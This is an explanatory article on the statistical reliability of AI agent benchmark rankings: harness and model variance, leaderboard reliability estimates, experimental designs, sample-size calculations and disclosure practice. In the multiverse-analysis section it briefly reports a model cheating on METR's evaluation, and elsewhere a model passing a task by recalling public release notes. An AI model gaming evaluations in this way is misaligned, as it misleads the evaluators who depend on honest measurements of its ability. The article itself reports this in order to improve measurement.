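| Tasks | Harnesses | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.54 |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.56 |
| 25 | 4 | 100 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.49 |

Spreading the same 100 runs over four harnesses helps far more than adding any number of tasks. But running a single task on 100 harnesses mainly measures which models are good at that task. Evaluators also have fewer harnesses to choose from than tasks.

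A reliability of 0.54 is easier to picture as a chance of getting a comparison right. If the effects follow a normal distribution, as Hardy and colleagues assume, the better of two randomly chosen models comes out ahead with probability

$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\sqrt{R}}{\pi}.$$

This is 76% for a reliability of 0.54, 85% for 0.79, and 50%, the same as tossing a coin, for a reliability of zero.

Any part of the set-up can be a facet. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) treated three families of prompts as a sample of the prompting strategies that people commonly use. Prompts, including their interactions with the models, contributed little variation compared with other sources.

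### Models and systems on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Hardy and colleagues took their main data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which a research group at Princeton University runs. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) introduced HAL in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* with 21,730 runs of 9 models on 9 benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. The version that Hardy and colleagues analysed has 29,923 runs on 1,117 tasks, with 54 models and 13 harnesses. The same model at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two models.

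The table gives their central estimates of reliability for ranking models and for ranking model–harness systems. The "unlimited tasks" column shows how reliable the model ranking would be if the benchmark had infinitely many tasks of the same kind.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Models | Models, unlimited tasks | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing published research | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.972 |
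| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.975 |
| ScienceAgentBench | Data analysis | 0.628 | 0.683 | 0.987 |
| tau-bench Airline | Customer service | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.944 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixing software bugs | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.993 |
| USACO | Programming contests | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.994 |
| GAIA | Questions that need several tools | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.990 |
| AssistantBench | Time-consuming web searches | 0.182 | 0.210 | 0.935 |
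| Online-Mind2Web | Using live websites | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.974 |

Reliability ranges from 0.935 to 0.994 for systems, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for models alone. Online-Mind2Web ranks systems very well, yet the better of two randomly chosen models would score higher on it only about 63% of the time.

The two columns don't conflict because they count the fit between a model and a harness differently. Someone who buys a model together with its harness keeps the benefit of a good fit, so a ranking of systems should reward it. Someone who wants to know which model is better with harnesses in general can't count on that benefit, so for them it is error. The reliability of a ranking of systems is therefore

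$$R_{\text{system}}=\frac{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_H^2+\sigma_{HM}^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_H^2+\sigma_{HM}^2+(\sigma_{TM}^2+\sigma_{TH}^2+\sigma_e^2)/n_T}.$$

Here $\sigma_H^2$ is the variance between harnesses, and $\sigma_{TH}^2$ is large if different harnesses suit different tasks. In the invented example, let these be 0.5 and 1. The differences between systems then have a variance of 2.3, the error with 100 tasks is about 0.05, and the reliability is 0.98. With the same 100 tasks and one harness, the reliability for models was 0.54. The harness-by-model variance of 0.8, which counted as error for models, is now part of what the test is meant to measure.

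Hardy and colleagues also estimate how well two harnesses agree on the order of the models when both use the same tasks. This agreement ranges from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, almost the same as the reliabilities for ranking models, 0.148 and 0.841. The formulas give similarly close values when a score comes from one harness (0.55 and 0.54 in the invented example), so the published reliabilities apparently describe rankings from a single harness. Rankings based on an average over several harnesses should be more reliable.

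### What more tasks and more benchmarks add

Adding tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking by at most 0.097, and that gain would be on tau-bench Airline, which has 50 tasks. Online-Mind2Web already has 300, and an unlimited number would raise its reliability by only 0.005, to 0.153. If the Online-Mind2Web figures describe a single harness, this ceiling means that the harness-by-model variance is about five and a half times the model variance. Adding another 300 tasks would show more precisely how each model performs with that harness, but hardly anything more about which model is better in general.

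Harnesses also affect which tasks an agent solves. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that, across the whole leaderboard, success on individual tasks varies more between harnesses than between models. An agent might solve the tasks that involve long files with one harness and those that involve web forms with another, but get the same total score with both, so comparing total scores would not reveal the difference.

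Across the leaderboard as a whole, differences between models account for only an estimated 3% of the variation in log-odds, while differences in difficulty between benchmarks and between tasks account for about 60%. A hard task lowers every model's chances but needn't change their order, so for a ranking, the 3% should be compared with the interactions that involve models. Most of these interactions become smaller when evaluators average over many tasks and benchmarks.

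Pooling benchmarks makes model rankings more reliable because a model that is unusually good at one kind of work gains less from it in an average over many kinds. *AI Cartography* (2026), a study of benchmark rankings, counts every statistical interaction involving the benchmark as error when the aim is to rank models across benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of about 0.44 for one benchmark and 0.75 for all nine with the same total number of tasks.

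Their estimates show where the gain comes from. The model variance is about 0.61 and the harness-by-model variance 0.13. There is also a benchmark-by-model variance of 0.27, and one of 0.30 for combinations of model and harness that work well only on a particular benchmark. If there are enough tasks to ignore the remaining terms, the reliability with one harness and one benchmark is

$$\frac{0.61}{0.61+0.13+0.27+0.30}\approx0.46.$$

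With nine benchmarks, the last two terms in the denominator shrink to a ninth and the reliability becomes 0.76. Both results are close to the published projections. The harness-by-model variance stays at 0.13 because adding benchmarks doesn't increase the number of harnesses being averaged.

Using fewer tasks would also save money. The full set of runs costs more than $47,000, while Hardy and colleagues estimate that about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71. They checked this by drawing random subsets of the real tasks. With 15 tasks per benchmark, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the ranking from the complete data, but a different model came first in about one subset in six. A test this small would be adequate for sorting models into rough groups, but much less adequate for identifying the best one.

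The discussion so far concerns rankings. A claim that a model scores above 60% requires *absolute reliability*, which also counts as error anything that raises or lowers all the scores together, such as a hard set of tasks or a poor harness. If task difficulty in the invented example has a variance of 5, the absolute reliability with 100 tasks and one harness is 0.42, compared with 0.54 for the ranking. Hardy and colleagues found that absolute reliability was also consistently lower than ranking reliability on the real benchmarks, and near zero on several. They advise against using the HAL data for absolute scores.

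### Testing every model with every harness

HAL collected its results from many separate evaluations, so most combinations of model, harness and benchmark are missing. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) tested every combination of five open-weight models, five harnesses (including Codex and Claude Code) and 107 medical tasks. They ran each combination with three seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices, for 8,025 runs in total. All the models ran on the same local system, with the same one-hour limit.

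The tasks cover four kinds of work. In MedTool, the agent chooses and applies medical calculators. In MedMemory, it finds a fact in a patient's long history. In MedPlanning, it processes clinical data, for example to find suitable drug trials, and in MedWeb, it does administrative work in a browser.

For each kind of work, Wang and colleagues write the average score of model $m$ with harness $h$ and seed $r$ as

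$$y_{mhr}=\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_h+\gamma_{mh}+\varepsilon_{mhr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is how far the model's average lies above or below it, and $\beta_h$ is the same for the harness. The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ is what remains of the pair's average after subtracting the other three, and $\varepsilon_{mhr}$ is the difference between one run and the pair's average. Squaring each kind of term and adding up over all the runs gives four sums of squares, which together equal the total variation. The *harness share* is

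$$\frac{SS_H+SS_{MH}}{SS_M+SS_H+SS_{MH}+SS_E},$$

where the subscripts stand for the model, the harness, their interaction and run-to-run variation.

In the invented table from the start, Model A scored 50% and 56% on the two harnesses, and Model B scored 44% and 62%. Both models average 53%, so $SS_M$ is zero. The harness averages are 6 points below and above 53%, so the harness sum of squares is $4\times6^2=144$. Each score also differs by 3 points from what the model and harness averages predict, so the interaction sum of squares is $4\times3^2=36$. The harness therefore accounts for 80% of the variation and the interaction for 20%, and the harness share, which includes both, is 100%.

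The real results are less extreme.

| Kind of work | Model | Harness | Interaction | Run-to-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedTool | 73.2% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| MedMemory | 47.4% | 25.4% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| MedPlanning | 36.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 39.8% |
| MedWeb | 73.2% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 8.0% |
| Average | 57.5% | 12.4% | 11.9% | 18.2% |

Harnesses account for about a quarter of score variation on average, and for as much as 40% on MedMemory. On MedPlanning, run-to-run variation accounts for more than the models do. Agents rarely succeed at those tasks, so one or two extra successes change a score a lot. An evaluator who ran that test only once could easily mistake luck for a difference between models.

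No harness was best for every model and task. Hermes, an open-source harness, led for three of the five models on MedTool, but Claude Code and Codex each led for one. Across the 20 combinations of model and kind of work, the best harness was clearly ahead of the runner-up in only two. In both, Claude Code led with GPT-OSS-120B, so these leads may not hold for other models.

Much of the harness effect came from whether the agent delivered an answer. On MedTool and MedMemory, the share of runs with an answer differed between harnesses by up to 54 percentage points for the same model. When Wang and colleagues compared scores only on the questions that a model answered with every harness, the scores differed by just 2 to 6 points in eight of ten cases. Missing answers would still be a problem for a hospital that uses one of these agents, but they are weak evidence that the model lacks the medical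 skill.

The team also built a simple harness in which it could switch off one feature at a time. With summaries of earlier work switched off, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's record of its browser work outgrew the input limit in 67 of 72 runs, and its average score fell by 39 points. The same change made no clear difference on MedTool, where the records are shorter. When the harness hid the tools behind a search function, the models found a tool and then called it by name, which the harness rejected. These details help explain why harness effects vary so much with the task.

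Sums of squares describe the particular models and harnesses in the grid, whereas the variances in generalizability theory describe the wider groups they represent. Converting the published shares to such variances with the standard formulas gives a reliability of about 0.65 to 0.86 for ranking these models with one harness and three runs, if the tasks stay the same. That is higher than most of the HAL benchmarks achieved. The conversion is very rough because there are only five models, and it uses percentages, whereas Hardy and colleagues use log-odds.

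### Similar models and different models

Zhang and colleagues oppose comparing agents without naming the harness. They claim that scores often vary at least as much between harnesses as between models. They measure *harness variance*, the variance of one model's scores across harnesses, and *model variance*, the variance of different models' scores with one harness. In the table of invented scores, harness variance averages 45 and model variance averages 9, a ratio of five to one.

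Wang and colleagues found the opposite for their five models, with ratios from 0.18 on MedTool to 0.64 on MedMemory. They contrast this with a ratio of 7.8 that Zhang and colleagues reported for three leading models and three versions of one harness on part of SWE-bench. The ratios can differ this much because model variance depends on which models are compared. Three leading models may have nearly equal scores, so the variance from the harness can be much larger than the variance between models.

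The same data can even support both conclusions. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models with five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. Eleven of the models ran with every harness, and dividing their published scores in the same way as before gives the shares below. The interaction share also includes some run-to-run variation.

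| Source of variation | All 11 models | Three highest-scoring models |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 96% | 2% |
| Harness | Less than 1% | 55% |
| Interaction | 4% | 43% |

The average scores of the 11 models range from 18.8% to 62.5%, so any harness will separate the best from the worst. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol have averages within 1.1 points of one another, and their order depends on the harness. Fable beats Astra by 63.0% to 55.4% with Claude Code, but Astra beats Fable by 65.3% to 61.0% with another harness, Pi. Koc and colleagues conclude that the choice of harness has little effect on performance, which is true of the averages over all the models but would mislead a buyer choosing among the top three.

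One ShellBench task shows how such an interaction can arise. The agent had to recommend a restaurant and name the files that supported its choice. It picked the right restaurant in nearly every attempt, but most attempts failed because it left out a file. GPT-6.1 Sol failed for this reason alone in eight of nine attempts with Codex and one of nine with OpenClaw.

Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, which had the highest average of the five harnesses, though only by 0.01 points. A more serious concern is that GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the top three models, also marked the answers to 90 of the 100 tasks. If it gives higher marks to answers written in its own style, its place in the top three is less certain.

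A statistical analysis can also miss interactions between models and harnesses if its equation has no term for them. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, analysed a varied collection of agent tasks and found that the range of scores across models was 5.2 times the range across harnesses. Their equation has one term for each model and one for each harness, so it assumes that a harness gives every model the same gain and that models never change rank between harnesses. The result is useful evidence about average effects, but it can't support the claim that a ranking would stay the same under a different harness.

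Interactions between model and harness may not carry over from one benchmark to another either. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, ran four harnesses with several models on six benchmarks and recorded how often runs ended normally with a result the evaluator could mark. Some model-harness pairs exceeded the rate predicted from their separate averages on one benchmark and fell below it on another. This agrees with the HAL estimates, in which benchmark-specific interactions between model and harness have a larger variance (0.30) than those that hold across benchmarks (0.13). A company that finds a good harness for its model on coding tasks should test the pair again before using it for customer service.

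### How far to trust the estimates

Each HAL benchmark has only two or three harnesses, which gives little data for estimating how much harnesses vary. Eleven of the 13 harnesses appear on a single benchmark. The problem is worst on USACO, where 13 models were tested in only 14 model–harness systems, so only one model ran with both harnesses. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, two models did. The figures of 0.375 and 0.543 for ranking models on these benchmarks are therefore based on almost no direct comparisons between harnesses.

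Hardy and colleagues fill the gaps with a Bayesian method, which starts with broad assumptions about each variance and adjusts them to fit the data. Models and harnesses that appear on several benchmarks link the results. Nine models appear on all nine benchmarks, and one general-purpose harness on eight. These links make the pooled estimates more certain than those for single benchmarks, but the starting assumptions matter more where there is little data.

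The estimates of agreement between harnesses are very uncertain. On Online-Mind2Web, the central estimate is 0.151 and the 95% interval is 0.004 to 0.577, so two harnesses might rank the models in almost unrelated orders or agree moderately well. On CORE-Bench Hard, the interval is 0.631 to 0.947, so harnesses probably agree better there. The order of the benchmarks between these two is much less certain.

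Reliability estimates can be imprecise even when every model is tested with every harness and task. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied generalizability theory to safety scores from every combination of five models, four harnesses and four benchmarks. The estimated reliability was 0.251, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.879, so the ranking of models could be anywhere from useless to very good. Five models were too few to estimate precisely how much models differ.

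Some estimates also depend heavily on the statistical method. For HAL as a whole, the task-by-model share of the variation was 0.4% with one standard method, 4% with the Bayesian method and 24% with a method based on distances between results. The distance method has no separate residual, so it assigns some of the unexplained variation to the interactions. Hardy and colleagues prefer the Bayesian figures because they suit pass-or-fail data with many missing results. Leaving out any one model hardly changed the main shares. Leaving out CORE-Bench Hard reduced the pooled reliability the most, so much of the evidence for a general ranking comes from that benchmark.

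The theory also treats the harnesses as a fair sample from a larger group. In HAL, each benchmark typically has a general-purpose harness and one or two that specialists designed for that type of task. Estimates from this mix may overstate the disagreement a buyer would find between two general-purpose products, or may understate it if future harnesses differ more than these do. The leaderboard also cannot show what would happen if an evaluator replaced one harness with another, because people chose which combinations to run.

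A perfectly reliable ranking can still measure the wrong thing. For example, if every harness allows web search, the ranking can reflect skill at finding published fixes. Comparing the ranking with an outside measure can help detect this.

Hardy and colleagues made such a comparison with four other agent benchmarks. Their estimates of general model ability matched the rankings on those benchmarks better than a simple average of HAL scores did, with average rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.46 respectively. But three of the four comparisons had only six or seven models, and the improvement was not statistically clear on any benchmark. The outside benchmarks were also agent tests with automatic marking, and one of them, the full SWE-bench Verified, has the faulty tests that OpenAI found in its audit.

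## Planning and reporting a sensitivity test

Most evaluators have one result to check and far fewer runs than a leaderboard. Suppose a software company finds that Model B repairs more bugs than Model A and wants to know whether that lead depends on how it ran the test. It first has to state the claim, list the choices it could have made differently, and decide which of them to vary together and how to score the results. Then it can run the tests enough times to learn something, analyse the results and report them.

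### The claim and the list of choices

A claim has to be specific to be testable, such as "Model B repairs at least 5 percentage points more of our customers' bugs than Model A, within an hour, with any harness we might buy" rather than "Model B is better at coding". Statisticians call the exact quantity a study is meant to estimate its *estimand*, and *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) applies the idea to AI, including cases where models change rank. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises similar advice from France's evaluation institute to begin with the decision the work will inform and the results that would change it.

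The list should contain every option that a competent evaluator testing the same claim might have picked. A test script that rejects correct repairs doesn't belong on it, because the company should fix the script. A ten-hour time limit doesn't belong either, because the claim is about one hour. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) makes this a formal condition by requiring all compared analyses to estimate the same quantity. Otherwise, their results may differ because the question changed.

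The people who write the list can bias it. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents analysed one survey dataset on immigration and welfare after receiving personas with opposing beliefs or none. They produced 4,392 analyses without major errors, and agents with opposing personas tended to make different choices. The company should therefore ask for additions to the list from someone who expects Model A to win. AI agents can also add to it, although *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) warns that they may share blind spots.

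### Which set-ups to run

Suppose the list has five choices with two options each. The table compares four designs.

| Design | Set-ups | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 6 | Each choice's effect from one starting point | Misses interactions between choices |
| Full factorial | 32 | All effects and interactions | Cost |
| Half fraction | 16 | Single effects and pairwise interactions | Mixes these with interactions among three or more choices |
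| Multiverse | Every defensible combination, up to 32 | Whether the conclusion survives | Can be hard to interpret |

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which several government institutes changed the temperature, token limit, prompt or tools, one at a time. Two open models, E and F, attempted each task in two sets of hacking exercises ten times. Changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect. Higher temperatures worsened Model E's performance but not Model F's, perhaps because the institutes had also restricted Model F to its more likely next words. Removing the tool also made the instructions inaccurate, because they still mentioned it, so the tool test changed two things at once.

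A full factorial design tests every combination of settings. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) did this with three aids for an agent that translates mathematics into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Averaged over the other settings, feedback from the Lean compiler added 32.3 points, a search tool added 6.8, and a translation tool added 0.9 (95% interval −2.1 to 4.0). Scores ranged from 19.75% to 36% in the four set-ups without feedback and from 58.75% to 62% in the four with it, so the other two aids mattered much less once the agent had feedback.

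*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five harness components with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. On a scale from 0 to 1, the bare agent scored 0.047, and tool use alone raised the score to 0.284. Three other components each helped a little on their own, but all four together scored only 0.213. Someone who had tested the components one at a time would have switched on all four. But the evidence for particular interactions is weak, because the test had only 100 questions and the study's statistical comparison favoured an equation without interactions over one with a term for every pair.

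A large grid can also leave no money for repeats. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) ran 144 combinations of six factors once each, so it has no direct measure of run-to-run variation.

A *fractional factorial* design runs a carefully chosen part of the grid. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) used 8 of the 16 combinations of four aids. To see how this works, code each choice $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ as −1 for off and +1 for on, and run only the combinations in which

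$$D=ABC.$$

We can then estimate the effect of each single choice separately from every pairwise interaction. But $AB$ equals $CD$ in every run, so we can't distinguish an interaction between $A$ and $B$ from one between $C$ and $D$. The researchers also ran the combination expected to be best based on the single effects, which was not among the eight. This is a sensible check on the assumption that interactions are small.

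With five choices, testing half the grid is enough to estimate every pairwise interaction separately. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) used such a design to study training choices, with two training runs for each of its 16 combinations. The tested part of the grid can also be less regular. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) ran 167 versions of a system that looks up documents before answering, enough to estimate all 28 pairwise interactions among eight choices, though some less precisely than others.

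### Reporting every defensible result

*Multiverse analysis* reports the conclusion under every defensible combination of choices. *IPMAN* (2026) traces the name to a 2016 paper on data processing by Steegen and colleagues. A closely related method, *specification-curve analysis*, sorts the results from lowest to highest and shows the choices that produced each one below it.

A multiverse analysis needs no new runs when the choices affect only the scoring or the statistics. For example, combining METR's three ways of treating GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating with five ways of fitting the curve would give 15 time horizons from the existing runs. When the choices affect what the model reads or does, a multiverse analysis needs as many runs as a full factorial design.

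Social scientists have used the method to check work done with AI. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) covers 960 combinations of decisions in a single study, including whether to use a language model or an older classifier. The closest example for rankings of AI models is *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026). It tests models that turn text into lists of numbers for search and comparison, varying the choice of datasets and the way of combining scores. Only one model, Llama-embed-nemotron-8b, performed robustly across all nine tasks in all five languages. An evaluator of agents would also need to vary harnesses and prompts.

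If Model B leads in 28 of the company's 32 set-ups, knowing which choices cause the four reversals is more useful than knowing that B leads in 87.5% of them. That percentage isn't the probability that B is better, because some set-ups are more plausible than others and many are nearly the same. *IPMAN* argues that the usual charts make it hard to see which choices cause reversals. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), which re-examines ten published papers with AI agents, partly addresses this by marking under each curve the three choices that most often overturned the published finding. If all four reversals in the company's test involve one harness, the company can avoid buying it.

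### Fixing the scoring first

Before the first run, the company should write down which comparison matters most and how it will mark attempts that crash, time out or involve cheating. *Pre-registration* means filing such a plan, with a date, where others can check it. Without such a plan, an evaluator who has seen the results can choose the rule that gives the outcome they prefer, perhaps without noticing.

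Trial runs help find bad rules. In a separate part of the exercise, on safety, Seah and colleagues used language models as judges. The first instructions listed only ways to fail, and the judges marked some successful runs as failures, so the team rewrote the instructions to define success as well. In the hacking tests, the instructions for one task gave a file's name as encrypt.txt instead of encrypt.py, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A plan can't list every such fault in advance, but it can require the evaluator to fix the fault and rerun every model, regardless of which one benefits.

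The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare automatic marks with human judgements on a representative sample. As in METR's study with maintainers, the human markers should not know who or what produced the work. They also should not see the automatic mark. Seah and colleagues hid the judge models' verdicts from the human markers after participants in an earlier exercise asked for this. The humans and the judge models disagreed on 15% to 41% of runs, depending on the judge model and the language.

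The evaluator can also make the judge one of the factors. *EO-Agents* (2026) uses a chain of three model roles to filter, write and judge research hypotheses. It tests all eight ways of assigning GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to these roles, with and without background information for the judge. If a judge favours hypotheses from its own model, this appears as an interaction between the writer and judge factors.

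### How many tasks and runs

Suppose the company wants to detect a 5-point difference between two harnesses with 80% power at the 5% level. This means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. Both harnesses attempt the same tasks once, with the same model. Tasks that both solve or both fail don't help to tell the harnesses apart, so the calculation depends on the share $d$ of tasks where they disagree. For a difference $\delta$, the number of tasks is approximately

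$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{d-\delta^2}{\delta^2}.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If the two harnesses' results differ on 20% of tasks, the company needs about 620 tasks. The results would differ on about 124 of these, and the model would solve about 31 more tasks with the better harness than with the other. If the results differ on 40% of tasks, the company needs about 1,250.

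If each harness had its own set of tasks, the company would need about 1,560 tasks per harness, assuming success rates of 50% and 55%. One set might happen to be easier than the other, and only more tasks can reduce that risk. Running both harnesses on the same tasks cuts total attempts from 3,120 to 1,240. The analysis loses most of this advantage unless it compares the harnesses task by task. For larger designs, NIST demonstrates the generalized linear mixed model, a type of regression that can estimate task difficulty and several sources of variation together.

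Repeating runs reduces the number of tasks needed, but only up to a point. If two runs with the same harness would disagree on 12% of tasks, running each task five times with each harness would cut the number of tasks the company needs from 620 to about 320, but raise the number of attempts from 1,240 to about 3,200. Even with unlimited repeats, the company would need about 240 tasks, because some tasks suit one harness and some suit the other. If the claim covers only the tasks in the test, this variation between tasks no longer adds uncertainty, and 100 tasks with four runs per harness would be enough.

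Detecting an interaction, such as a 5-point difference between two models' gains from a harness, takes more data. If the two models' results vary independently, the company would need roughly 1,240 tasks, about as many as SWE-bench Verified and the public part of SWE-bench Pro combined.

These figures are a reason for caution about findings of "no significant effect". On the larger set of hacking exercises, which had 79 tasks, one of the new prompts lowered Model F's average from 56.5% to 50.8%. An effect of that size could matter to a user, but Seah and colleagues had too few tasks to establish it, and they acknowledge their limited statistical power.

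### Whether the test works the same way for every model

Even a precise comparison can mislead if the test measures different things in different models. *Measurement invariance* means that test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of success on each task, whatever group they belong to. In symbols adapted from *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), with $X_i$ for the result on task $i$, $\theta$ for ability and $g$ for the group,

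$$P(X_i=1\mid\theta,g)=P(X_i=1\mid\theta).$$

A group can be a family of models, a language or a harness. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified includes a likely violation, the task that GPT-5.2 passed by recalling release notes. An equally good programmer who had not read them would probably have failed.

Researchers who use questionnaires often assume that each answer is a baseline plus a multiple of the trait, with some random error. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) explains how to estimate the baselines and multipliers separately for people and for language models. If they differ, the same answers don't indicate the same trait. The paper shows this happening with a personality test and concludes that AI should be evaluated with tests designed for it.

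The standard check for a single task is *differential item functioning*, in which the researcher matches test-takers on ability and checks whether one group still fails the task more often. Matching is difficult with AI models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) explains that, on translated benchmarks, the language itself changes a model's overall performance. The paper instead checks whether questions keep the same order of difficulty across languages. Its authors know of no earlier systematic test of invariance across languages for such benchmarks.

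The company could do something similar with several models and two harnesses, then read the tasks whose difficulty rank changes most between harnesses. A change in rank isn't necessarily a flaw. If one harness makes long files harder to repair, the test should still include long files if the company's customers have them.

### Changing the evaluator

A team can vary everything on its list and still overlook one of its own habits. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports 2024 tests in which American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks. On grade-school mathematics problems, the American institute measured 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%.

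The three teams then shared their code and transcripts. They traced the gaps to token limits and how their programs extracted the final answer, and the Singaporean figure rose to 96.2%. On a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the scores were 82.7, 77.5 and 73.3 out of 100. The American team had put more work into its prompt and asked the model to reason first. The remaining difference reflects how much help each team chose to give the model, since no team had made a mistake on this test.

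When independent teams run the same benchmark, their results show the combined effect of many choices, including some that nobody would have thought to list. But the teams can't identify the cause of a difference until they compare their work, and any faults in the benchmark affect all their results. The Network concluded that pre-registration and an agreed way to report negative results would help. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the Network's second exercise, which extended the joint testing to different languages.

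People who disagree about a result can also plan a test together, which psychologists call *adversarial collaboration*. For example, ARC Prize and OpenAI could agree on the games, the number of runs and four set-ups that cover every combination of retained reasoning and compaction being on or off. Both would write down their predictions before the first run. The results would show how much each feature contributes, which OpenAI's experiment could not. They wouldn't settle whether taking notes is part of the ability being tested.

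### Disclosure, recalibration and cost

Zhang and colleagues propose that every published agent score come with a *Harness Card*. The table lists the card's seven parts, filled in for the most elaborate harness in their experiment.

| Part | What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs, with what access and limits | 50 steps of up to 120 seconds |
| Tools | Available tools and error messages | Only tools relevant to the task |
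| Context | What the model sees of earlier work | 32,000 tokens, with summaries of older steps |
| Scheduling | Rules for retrying and stopping | Three tries, with a return to an earlier state if needed |
| Observability | What the harness records | Full transcripts |
| Verification | Checks on the agent's work | Self-checks and detection of repeated actions |
| Governance | Permissions and human approval | A list of permitted actions |

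The card does not explicitly include the container's memory, which mattered in Anthropic's resource experiment, so evaluators should add it. They should also publish the results for each task, because readers need these to catch mistakes. For example, Seah and colleagues say in their closing summary that Model F got worse at high temperatures, but their detailed results show that it was Model E. Some details have to stay private, though. Canada's AI safety institute, in advice summarised by UK AISI, favours maximum transparency but would withhold sensitive test material, such as questions about biological weapons.

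Besides disclosure, Zhang and colleagues want evaluators to report how much scores vary between harnesses and how often models swap ranks. In their own experiment, three models with similar scores attempted 100 tasks twice with each of three harnesses. Six of the nine possible comparisons reversed the order of two models. But three of those six reversals depend on a lead of half a point, or one attempt out of 200, so a count of reversals should come with an estimate of chance variation.

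The whole grid cost $215.79, or about 12 cents per attempt. The company's 1,240 attempts would cost about $150 at that price, and $12,400 at the $10 average of AISI's long hacking runs. On a benchmark where one run costs $17,000, an evaluator may be able to afford only a fractional design or a small pilot. Seah and colleagues recommend quick trials on a few representative tasks to find good settings for each model. Such trials can reveal large effects but are too small to rule out moderate ones.

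Evaluators can stop some parts of the set-up from affecting scores, instead of reporting the effect. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench tried this in August 2026 with version 4.0. Following Anthropic's method, they ran the tasks with plenty of spare time, memory and processing power, then chose limits that did not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. The maintainers also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, two because every current model always solved them and two because solutions were public.

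Users can tell from the new version numbers what to do with old results. If the first number changes, for example after new prompts or resource limits, evaluators must run the models again. If the second changes, they can re-mark saved runs, and if the third changes, the scores stay the same.

Generous limits don't suit every model equally. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its output limit, and it used 21.6 billion tokens on the benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The method also works only for settings where adding more eventually stops making a difference, such as memory. It doesn't work for a choice between two prompts or two ways of summarising old work.

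Disclosing those choices doesn't stop scores from depending on them. A reader comparing two Harness Cards may find ten differences and be unable to tell which one caused the gap in scores. A developer could also try many harnesses, publish the one that favours its model and fill in the card truthfully. Zhang and colleagues concede that disclosure alone may not prevent this. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) cites a study by Baumann and colleagues that suggests how much such selection can change results. In research that used language models to label data, someone could have reversed the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects by deliberately choosing the model and prompt.

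Requiring all developers to use the same harness would stop them from choosing a favourable one, but the shared harness might suit some models better than others. A developer that names its harnesses before the runs and publishes every result has less room to pick favourable results, and a rival can still add a harness that the developer left out.
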